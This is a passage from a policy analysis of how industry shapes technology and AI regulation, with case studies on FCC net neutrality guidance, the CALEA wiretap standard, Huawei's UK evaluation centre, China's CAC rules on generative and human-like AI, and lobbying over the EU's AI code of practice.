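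The FCC partly makes up for this by publishing its first notice unusually early. Only about 11% of its notices between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a proposed rule. In the rest, the agency asked questions, so its disclosure rule covered discussions that other agencies hold privately before they draft a rule. Some participants told the GAO's auditors that they found it harder to comment on a subject than on proposed text. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by requiring disclosure from the day its staff start work on a rule and publishing a full draft later.

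### Guidance the FCC could not enforce

In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement with a short list of principles for the internet, including customers' freedom to use the lawful applications of their choice. The FCC had not followed the procedure for making a binding rule. Comcast, a large cable company, then slowed some uploads by customers using peer-to-peer programs such as BitTorrent, which let people send one another pieces of files. In August 2008 the FCC ruled that this violated the statement.

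Comcast challenged the ruling and won in April 2010. The FCC had no explicit power over how internet providers managed their traffic, so it needed to show that the ruling helped it carry out another duty Congress had given it. It relied mostly on passages of law where Congress described national policy. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2010), held that statements of policy don't create such duties by themselves.

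Comcast had already abandoned the practice, and *D.C. Circuit Reverses FCC Regulation of Broadband Network Management Practices* (Savage and Scott, 2010) calls it a "former" one. So the guidance changed the company's conduct even though the FCC couldn't enforce it, much as Parrillo's interviews would suggest. A competitor that had followed the 2005 statement would have gone without a cheap way to relieve congestion and gained no legal protection, because the FCC had no valid case against anyone. But it would have avoided a long public fight and had less to change when the FCC adopted binding rules in 2010 and stricter ones in 2015.

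The 2015 rules didn't settle whether companies could zero-rate certain services, which means not counting them against a customer's monthly data allowance. AT&T, for example, zero-rated its own video service, DirecTV Now. Customers like free data, but rival video services that count against the allowance are at a disadvantage. The FCC decided to judge each plan separately, and in late 2015 its staff began asking companies about theirs.

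The staff published their conclusions on 11 January 2017 in the FCC's *Policy Review of Mobile Broadband Operators' Sponsored Data Offerings* (2017), nine days before President Trump took office. They thought AT&T's plan likely broke the rules and Verizon's probably did too, according to Next TV's *Wireless Bureau Zeros Out Zero Rating Report* (2017). On 3 February, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, the same bureau closed the inquiries and withdrew the report, along with any guidance in it. Pai had already warned that such actions "can quickly be undone", according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Ends 'Zero-Rating' Review*.

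An operator that had closed its plan on 12 January would have upset its customers to comply with a report that lasted 23 days, while one that waited would have lost nothing. T-Mobile was in the best position because it could keep the same plan whether or not the report stood. According to Fierce Network's *FCC drops inquiries into zero-rated data*, it accepted any content provider that met certain technical criteria, which eased the worry about favouritism.

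In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to build a reporting system, building early paid off only if the rule was more than about 83% likely to arrive. Nobody could sensibly have put the chance that the zero-rating report would survive that high. Republicans had asked the FCC to leave controversial matters to the next administration, as JD Supra (2017) notes, and a bureau's staff could withdraw the report as easily as they had issued it. A binding rule would have taken a new rulemaking to remove. A company that plans to comply early may therefore have good reason to prefer a formal rule, even a slightly stricter one, because it protects the investment for longer. (That protection has limits. The FCC repealed the 2015 rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.)

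AI guidance faces the same risk when it depends on the current leadership of one office. Labs can limit the risk as T-Mobile did, by choosing measures they would be willing to keep even if the guidance changed. Stronger security for model weights is a better choice than a reporting format that only one agency uses, because it also protects the lab's most valuable property.

### A wiretap standard written by the industry

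The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap when they have legal authority. Congress left the technical details to the industry. A company that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, and anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to change it.

The industry published its interim standard, J-STD-025, in 1997. The FBI and the Justice Department wanted it to include nine more capabilities, which became known as the punch list. One was the ability to capture digits that a suspect dials after a call connects, which might be a second telephone number but might also be a bank PIN. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the standard already gave police too much, including the location of mobile phones. Privacy advocates and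 the industry both argued that the nine items went beyond the law, as RCR Wireless' *Law Enforcement Gives Legal Justification for Punch List* reported.

The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept everything in the industry's text and added six of the nine items. In August 2000 an appeals court upheld the parts on location and packet data but threw out four of the six additions (Khlopin, 2000, *D.C. Circuit CALEA Opinion Released*). The court wanted the FCC to justify the cost of those four. The Justice Department responded by citing contracts it had signed with four equipment manufacturers (Gregson, 2000, *DOJ/FBI*). The FCC reinstated all four additions in its *Order on Remand* (2002).

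The industry benefited from writing the first draft, since the FCC kept every capability the industry had included and rejected three that the FBI wanted. This doesn't prove that the companies left things out to save money, because the FBI was biased towards more surveillance and the three rejected items may simply have exceeded the law. The case does show that a private text can serve as the basis of a legal duty if its critics can appeal to somebody with the power to change it. But this process caused delays. The FCC pushed the compliance deadline back from October 1998 to June 2000, and it was still settling the contents of the standard eight years after Congress had passed the law.

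Early compliance was also much safer here than under the internet guidance. A telephone company that built to J-STD-025 in 1998 later had to add features, but it didn't have to remove any. The duty came from Congress, so a change of chairman couldn't end it.

Drafters of AI standards should be careful about copying this arrangement, because the FBI was an unusually good critic. It used the wiretaps itself, so it knew what was missing, and it had the lawyers and money to pursue the matter for years. A government cybersecurity agency might play the same role for a standard on hacking risks. The people a model might harm in other ways usually won't know which tests a lab left out, so someone would need to be assigned to check. Experts also move between the two sides. During the dispute, the FBI's lead official on CALEA left to start a consultancy affiliated with the telecommunications industry's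 law firm, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC asks for advice to justify CALEA punch list*.

### Testing at the supplier's expense

British telephone companies bought much of their network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried that accidental or deliberate flaws in it could let a foreign state spy on the networks or shut them down. The government responded with the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could examine the company's source code. From 2014 the centre was supervised by an oversight board, which was chaired by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre and included Huawei representatives.

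The HCSEC Oversight Board told the government each year how far it could rely on the arrangement. The board was satisfied in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It offered "only limited assurance" of this for 2017–18, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, because the centre's work had exposed new risks in Huawei's engineering processes.

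In March 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, as Corbett (2019) reported in *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment*. Huawei hadn't fixed the problems from the year before. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019), the board didn't blame the Chinese state for the defects. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* reported that the board again found only limited progress in 2020 and left its level of assurance unchanged.

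Huawei (2019) replied that the board's report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment, and set out a timetable for a programme to transform its engineering. The claim about backdoors went too far, because the board had attributed the defects it found to poor engineering but had not established that nobody had hidden anything. Badly written software also makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise, and an attacker can use an accidental flaw just as well.

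In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G networks. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and required them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main reason was new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips and design tools. British officials thought they would be unable to vouch for the replacements. The critical reports of 2018 and 2019 had not led to a ban.

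The case for the centre is that it found real defects and the board published them, even though this hurt Huawei, which funded the centre. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year and had no major concern in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The board's standard yearly verdict also made any deterioration easy to see. Because British officials knew roughly how bad Huawei's engineering was, they could cap its share and keep it away from sensitive parts of the network. Without the centre, they would have had to choose between trusting Huawei and banning it on suspicion.

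Critics can reply that access gave the government no control, since it led to the same complaint three years in a row. The engineers who could fix the software worked for Huawei in China, and the board could only advise. Operators kept running the equipment in the meantime. The centre may even have helped Huawei's sales, since the company cited its openness to inspection in its reply as a reason to trust it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the government had persuasion at the bottom and a ban at the top, with very little in between. Parliament filled part of that gap in 2021 with a law that lets the government set security duties for operators and fine them heavily.

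The centre was a much better source of information than one would expect from a body owned by Huawei, probably because the British government cleared its staff and led the board that judged its work. It mostly failed to get defects fixed, and the SEC's supervisors had the same trouble at Bear Stearns. It is unclear whether Huawei was worse than its competitors, because Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson or Nokia.

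### From network equipment to AI models

Governments that test AI models before release, as the US Commerce Department does, also depend on developers for access and repairs. Governments and developers should therefore agree in advance on what follows a bad result, such as delaying a release or limiting it to a few customers until testers confirm that the lab has fixed a serious weakness. Publishing a verdict in the same form for every model would help too, since outsiders learned a lot when the wording changed from "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance", and the change revealed no flaw that an attacker could use.

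The centre also had to show that the source code its staff examined was the code running in British networks, and for years it struggled to do so. AI testers would face the same problem, because a lab can keep training a model after testing ends or change the filters around it. They would need some proof that the version they examined is the one customers get.

AI models differ from telecommunications equipment in ways that make joint testing harder. Huawei's equipment stayed in use for years, so even a slow inspection was useful, but a lab may replace a model within months and give testers only days or weeks with it. Engineers can also trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and check the fix. They can't trace a model's ability to help with a cyberattack this way, and safety training may hide that ability from a test without removing it.

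The political incentives also differ, because Britain was judging a foreign supplier and its operators could buy from two European ones. A government that tests its own country's leading labs, and wants them to stay ahead of foreign competitors, will find it harder to publish a bad verdict or act on one. But a lab that serves a model from its own computers can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas Huawei's customers had to update or replace equipment all over the country.

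## How does consultation work in Chinese AI rulemaking?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that has led China's AI rulemaking, meets companies privately and doesn't publish the comments it receives. The public can't look up which companies met it about a proposed rule, as they can with the US Federal Communications Commission. Researchers therefore look for influence mainly in where a rule's wording came from and how the text changed between the draft and final versions.

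China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or risk. The CAC has led rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), AI-generated media (January 2023), generative AI services such as chatbots (August 2023) and human-like companions (July 2026).

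### From idea to rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events create a problem. President Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology shape how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Party and government bodies then turn some of those ideas into regulatory text. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Xi can block anything he dislikes, but he doesn't appear to have directed the details of the AI rules.

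The rules for food couriers show how an idea can travel through the funnel. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a September 2020 Chinese magazine article which reported that couriers were running red lights to meet delivery times set by an algorithm. The article drew on years of work by sociologists and caused a public outcry, and state media called for more oversight. The following summer, seven agencies told the platforms to loosen their algorithms, and the CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect couriers' pay and rest. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the article had prompted this clause. Journalists and scholars prevailed over the delivery companies, but couriers who organised strikes had much less success, and police often detained their leaders.

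The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but has less expertise in AI, so it relies on outsiders when drafting AI rules. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, and it asks some of them to write parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public. The CAC then revises it and sends it to the ministries again, some of which may sign the final version. Adding a signatory can change the text. For example, when China's competition regulator joined the rule on recommendation algorithms, the final version gained a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition.

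Public consultation usually consists of one round of comments, which people send by email, by post or through a government website (Brussee, 2026, *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*). The government requires a comment period of at least 30 days for formal rules. The CAC has no regular procedure for discussing comments with those who send them, but it does hold closed meetings with invited companies and experts, usually separately from the public round.

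Some companies hear about a rule long before the draft is published. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state bodies, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's committee held workshops with the leading platforms, drafted a self-discipline pledge and asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. By 2020 it was offering a certificate for news recommendation systems. The certificate didn't give companies full legal protection, but Sheehan writes that it gave them a sense of where regulation was heading. The CAC didn't publish its draft rule on recommendation systems until August 2021.

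Chinese regulators also publish rules that they expect to replace, some with "interim" in their titles. After a face-swapping app became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store in August 2019, the CAC issued rules on synthetic video and audio within about three months. The labelling requirements were vague, and the CAC wrote more detailed ones later. Issuing provisional rules lets officials correct mistakes quickly, but a company that builds to the current text has to expect to rebuild.

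### How deepfakes became "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who used AI to put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic films. The Party's Central Committee used the Chinese equivalent of this word when it called for regulation in December 2020. The rule that followed replaced it with "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent promoted it in May 2020.

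Tencent owns WeChat, streaming services and online games, so it could use AI-generated media in many products. Its research institute argued in a report that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all such media deepfakes, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged that the technology could be used for fraud and misinformation, but it described at length its uses in entertainment, education and health care, and urged governments not to rush. The CAC adopted the term "deep synthesis" in its January 2022 draft.

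The term's origin is fairly clear, but how it reached the drafters is less clear. Sheehan thinks Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or regulators may have picked it up after it had spread. Brussee attributes it to business lobbying, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

It is also unclear whether Tencent gained much. Officials had been thinking mainly about face swaps, but Tencent's report covered many other kinds of AI-generated media. The final rule adopted this wider definition and also covered generated text and edited images. It required labels on generated content, checks on users' prompts and security assessments for some services. Sheehan accepts that regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. Black's point that a shared vocabulary shapes what officials think about probably applies here, but a company that supplies the vocabulary can't be sure it will lead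 to a narrower rule.

The CAC and two ministries signed the rule on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

### What changed in the generative AI rules

The deep synthesis rule already covered generated text, but the CAC decided that chatbots needed a separate one. It published a draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT appeared, and accepted comments until 10 May. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version on 13 July. Ten experts had analysed the draft for an online forum, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

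The table compares the main provisions, with the draft and final article numbers in brackets. It relies on the draft text in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) and the comparison in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
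| Scope (2, 2) | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | The same, but with an explicit exemption for organisations that don't offer them to the public |
| Training data (7, 7) | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data |
| Accuracy (4, 4) | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must make output more accurate and reliable |
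| Liability for output (5, 9) | Providers are responsible as producers of the generated content, a new legal category | Providers are responsible as producers of online information content, an existing category, and must sign agreements with users |
| Banned output (15, 14) | Providers must filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
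| Security assessment and filing (6, 17) | All public services, before launch | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise the public |
| Inspection (17, 19) | Providers must describe their data and algorithms | Providers must explain these and supply technical and data support |
| Penalties (20, 21) | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no mention of fines or termination |

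Commentators usually treat the change in scope as the most important, but it probably wasn't the complete reversal that it appears to be in English. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* lists it first, and Brussee says that it overturned a core principle of the draft. The English translation of the draft extends the rule to all research, development and use of generative AI. But Sun and Zeng argue in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that this is a mistranslation, and that the Chinese sentence covers development and use only where somebody also provides a service to the public. The Chinese text supports their reading. The draft didn't make clear who counted as "the public", for example when a developer licensed a model to one company for internal use. The final text clarified this, which mattered a lot to companies.

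The accuracy rules changed more. As Brussee explains with an example from the lawyer Jeremy Daum, a picture of a dragon is accurate as folklore but not as zoology, so a provider can't guarantee in advance that everything its model produces will be true. The draft judged providers by results, while the final version mostly judges them by their effort.

Nobody outside the government can be certain who obtained each change, but some requests were public. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does this. Industry representatives and lawyers complained that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of training data from the open internet or from other models, and the CAC softened the clause on accuracy. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*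 identifies talks with industry as the likely reason for dropping the three-month deadline, which would have been especially hard on open-source developers. Sun and Zeng think that feedback from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes close to the industry ministry, helped shape the final version.

The ministries are the most likely source of three new articles that promote AI development. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the co-signatories of the final version included the state planning agency and the science ministry, whose job is to encourage technology. The timing also fits, since the CAC approved a version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed, but all seven agencies took another seven weeks to publish the final text. The public doesn't know which changes came before 23 May.

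The final version also dropped two clauses about users. One required them to give their real names. Removing it probably made little difference, because it only repeated a duty from the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis rule also requires real names. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, nevertheless concluded that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously. The other clause banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed. Removing it benefited companies, and no public request for the change appears in the published accounts.

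The CAC kept its main controls on content. Output still has to reflect "core socialist values", and the final version extends this duty to users. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

### Comparing 25 drafts with their final texts

To find out whether the generative AI rules were typical, Brussee collected the legal documents that the CAC had issued or drafted between 2014 and 2023, 49 final texts and 33 drafts. For the 25 documents with both versions, he measured how similar the draft was to the final text.

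One of his measures is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a draft reads "providers must ensure accurate data" and the final text reads "providers must improve data quality", they share three words (providers, must, data) out of seven different words in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. Two identical texts would score 1.

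His other measure, cosine similarity, treats each text as a list of word counts and measures the angle between the two lists. In the same example, each sentence has five words, each used once. Multiplying the counts word by word and adding the results gives 3. Dividing that by the product of the two lists' lengths, √5 × √5 = 5, gives 0.6. Brussee reports both measures because Jaccard similarity responds more strongly when a concept enters or leaves a text.

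He also rated each subject by how strong the CAC's own preferences probably were before it consulted anyone. They were strong for censorship, critical infrastructure and the CAC's own procedures, moderate for AI and data exports, and weak for consumer protection. The median Jaccard similarity between draft and final version was 0.53 where preferences were weak and 0.78 where they were strong. If the two versions have the same number of distinct words, they share about 69% of those words at a score of 0.53 and 88% at 0.78.

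Draft rules on online censorship are a fairly reliable guide to the final rules, so companies can build to them without much risk. Building early is riskier for rules on personal information, AI and data exports, because those drafts changed more.

Texts also tended to change more when more agencies signed them. The correlation between the number of issuing agencies and similarity was −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine measure. Both are weak and fall short of the roughly 0.40 usually needed for statistical significance with 25 documents. The relationship became much stronger when Brussee left out one exception, a 2022 rule on cybersecurity reviews that 13 agencies issued with hardly any changes. He suggests that national security explains the exception, which is plausible, but it is easier to find a reason for leaving out a document after seeing the results.

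Two other factors, novelty and expected public controversy, made no clear difference to how much the documents changed. Brussee classed eight of the 25 documents as breaking new ground, such as the first rules on blockchains, and they changed about as much as the others. Documents on subjects he expected to be controversial with the public also changed no more than the rest overall. Among these, rules on personal information changed a lot, while rules on online censorship, where the public's dispute is with the state, changed very little.

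The generative AI rules fit the pattern for agencies, as they had the second-highest number of issuers and were the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history. But they are a poor example of a general opening to public comment, because the CAC has consulted on almost all its new rules since 2019 and Brussee found no sign that the consultations had become more meaningful.

Like the American studies of comments and private meetings, his study can show that a text changed but not why. The number of agencies might matter because officials use public comments to settle disputes with each other, or because each agency adds clauses of its own, as the competition regulator did. Brussee also warns that closed-door talks may continue during the comment period, so some of the changes may not result from public comments. His conclusions don't cover those talks, which could have more influence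 than the comments. The scores can also miss an important change. For example, changing "must" to "may" in one article doesn't affect the Jaccard score if both words already appear elsewhere in the document.

### Rules on sending data abroad

Even a heavily revised draft can become a bad rule. Data-export rules were among the documents that changed most after consultation, but the security assessments that the CAC introduced in 2022 for sending data out of China proved unworkable. The CAC's local offices couldn't cope with the applications and approved only a handful in the first year or two. In 2024 the CAC issued new rules that effectively reversed many of the restrictions.

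Brussee thinks the CAC might have avoided this if it had taken companies' concerns more seriously. The episode suggests that even powerful regulators can use comments, because they need to know whether their own staff can carry out a rule. It also shows why early compliance can be expensive in China. A company that had moved its data processing into the country to avoid the assessments could have found two years later that it hadn't needed to.

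### How companies prepare for official checks

Much of the contact between Chinese AI companies and officials takes place after the rules are final, when a company registers its product. The rule on recommendation algorithms created a registry for algorithms that could influence public opinion, and later rules reused that registry. A company must describe the algorithm, list the datasets used to train it and upload a security assessment. The CAC publishes a short version and keeps the rest private. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for one app because it contained several algorithms.

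On paper, this is only a filing. In an early meeting with ByteDance, which owns TikTok, CAC officials showed so little technical understanding that the company's staff had to explain its algorithms with metaphors. But Sheehan reports that when generative AI services arrived in 2023, regulators began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough for release. Companies and officials worked out what counted as safe enough in informal exchanges. Although the final generative AI rule narrowed the duty to file and no longer explicitly required filing before launch, in practice the filing became close to a licence. By 4 September 2023, three weeks after the rule took effect, 11 companies had reportedly received approval. Sun and Zeng point out that some of them may not have been obliged to file, and may have done so to reduce later legal risk.

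In October 2023 the informal tests began to turn into written ones. TC260, a national committee for information security standards that works under the CAC, published a draft standard for companies to meet before they register a model. Each training dataset had to contain less than 4% objectionable material, and more than 90% of the model's answers to sensitive questions, such as those about politics and ethnicity, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, because otherwise it could pass easily by refusing to answer.

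Standards like this give companies a much clearer target than the April draft did. A developer can run the test on its own computers, retrain the model and run the test again before any official sees it. The drawback is that companies also help to write the tests. More than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase, helped to draft the country's first industry standards for assessing generative AI, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, introduced in 2023. The CAC was still revising its rule at about that time. Between May and July, TC260 also published lists of 48 planned national standards, three of them on generative AI.

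Companies know which tests are practical, so it would be hard to write good tests without their help. But a company that helps choose a test can steer it towards problems the company has already solved. Public comments on the rule don't correct this, because the standard, not the rule, sets the numbers.

### The rules for human-like AI

The CAC's newest AI rules cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports heated discussion of the draft in China's AI community. The CAC and four other departments released the final rules on 10 April (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*,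 2026), and they took effect on 15 July.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that simulate human personality or engage in emotional interaction | Only those that offer sustained emotional interaction |
| Minors | Companionship services need a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Design goals | No designs meant to replace social contact, manipulate users or encourage addiction | The same |
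| Reports to regulators | At launch and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same |

The change in scope helps companies most. As Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) interprets the draft, it could have covered a customer-service bot with a name and a friendly manner. The final rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report. No published source shows who asked for this change. On 1 April, nine days before the final rules were released, Mayer Brown advised companies to assess the draft's requirements proactively. A company that did so and started adapting an ordinary customer-service bot to meet them would have wasted some of that work.

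The final text is stricter for children than the draft, which let minors use companionship services with a guardian's consent. The final Article 8 bans providers from offering minors virtual relatives, partners or similar intimate relationships, according to 张 and 蔡 (2026) in a Guangdong newspaper article, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. Companies presumably didn't ask for this change.

Many of the other duties survived. Providers still have to warn users that they are talking to a machine and watch for signs of dependence. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, they must assess safety and report to provincial regulators before launching a service, and again when they reach the user thresholds. The state also wants the industry to grow. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), an article in a Chinese economic newspaper, lists care for children and companionship for the elderly among the uses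 the rules encourage. The rules also provide for official sandbox platforms. A senior official at a state standards institute told the newspaper that the next step was to write supporting standards, so companies will probably have another chance to shape what the rules require.

Two large companies complied before the deadline. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 5 July, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were moving to withdraw custom agents, the personalised chatbots that users had created. Users lost a product, so the compliance was more than symbolic. It may have gone further than the rules required, because a user could presumably have built an agent for translation or homework, which the rules don't cover. Checking each agent would have taken more work than closing them all. Private talks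 about which agents the rules covered might have saved the harmless ones, but there is no public record of any such talks.

### Did consultation fix an unworkable rule, or did business win?

The 2023 changes can be read as outsiders correcting the CAC's technical mistakes. Nobody could have guaranteed the truth of billions of pages of training data, and a rule that nobody can obey gives officials a reason to punish whomever they like. The metaphors used at the ByteDance meeting suggest that the CAC needed the advice, and it acted within about two months. The data-export rules are an example of officials issuing a rule that their own offices couldn't administer.

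The other reading is that companies won where their interests matched the state's industrial goals, and lost elsewhere. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train AI models. MERICS argues that this put the CAC's focus on security in open conflict with China's ambition to lead in technology. Brussee suggests that companies could have presented slower development as a security risk in itself. The planning and science ministries had their own reasons to accept that argument.

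If the CAC had only been correcting mistakes, it would have kept the ban on profiling users, since a provider can choose not to do it, and the fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which are small for a large company. It dropped both but kept the demand that a chatbot never produce subversive content, which is about as hard to guarantee as accuracy. Officials made that demand workable by setting pass marks for it.

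Technical correction explains why some clauses had to change, but the state's priorities better explain which ones did. Business influence alone doesn't explain the results either. Delivery platforms lost to public anger over couriers, and companion apps lost their young users. Large internet companies also spent 2020 to 2022 under a regulatory crackdown, which they would surely have stopped if they could. Chinese companies seem to get their way when a powerful ministry wants the same thing. Brussee similarly concludes that the CAC takes comments seriously when they advance its goals.

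This seriously limits consultation as a form of oversight. The closest thing in China to the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed is public outrage. It helped couriers because the Communist Party was already worried about inequality, but it would do less for someone complaining about censorship or about a danger no ministry had taken up.

Most of the rules so far concern what AI systems say, show or recommend. Consultation on the risks of more capable models has started as it did for the earlier rules, with an industry committee. In September 2023 the alliance that had studied recommendation algorithms for the CAC set up a new committee on AI safety and security, under the same director. By December it had previewed a framework for managing AI risks. The earlier committee's work became a certificate and then contributed to a binding rule. If the new committee's work follows the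 same path, the companies that build China's most capable models will help define the risks before the public sees a draft.

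## Who shaped the European code of practice for AI models?

The European Union published three drafts of its code of practice for AI models before the final text appeared in July 2025. Position papers that several companies sent privately are also public, because Germany requires lobbyists to file what they send to its ministries and members of parliament. Anyone can therefore compare a company's request with the clause it wanted to change, which is seldom possible for Chinese rules.

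### Broad duties and a detailed code

The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a few broad articles. Article 53 requires every developer to document its models, inform the companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation has to be or who should do it.

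The code fills in such details in three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while the one on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers aren't on the list.

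A company that doesn't sign the code may show its compliance in another way, as Chatham House explained in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), but the Commission has made that option less attractive. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the code, and it promised to treat those that hadn't implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The Commission warns that such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, which gave companies reason to contest its wording.

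### Who got time with the drafters

The European Commission's AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and opened the process that September. It picked independent experts, 13 according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, to lead four working groups and write the text. Close to 1,000 people from industry, universities and civil society took part. They could comment in meetings or, under the Commission's procedure, in writing within two weeks. Drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to a participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Unlike the telephone companies in the American wiretap case, which wrote the first version of their own standard, the AI companies had to persuade the independent experts.

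Model developers had a special opportunity to shape the code because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It found that 15 of the developers on the reported list of invitees, nearly half, were American companies.

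The other 350 or so organisations had less access. In the large online meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Insiders told the investigators that the AI Office never circulated the minutes of the developers' workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

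Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be right, because developers were roughly 30 of nearly 400 organisations but had more time with the chairs, who decided what to write without a vote.

Giving developers that extra time makes sense because they have to carry out the measures and know which ones won't work. The missing meeting minutes are harder to defend. If the FCC's disclosure rule had applied, Pfister Fetz could have read within days what Google had told the chairs, and answered it.

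The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone, the lead firm, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, owned the second firm. The third, a think tank, took membership fees from Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions. But the consultants also summarised written comments, and with hundreds of organisations writing in, the chairs might never see a point that a summary left out.

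### Three provisions from draft to final text

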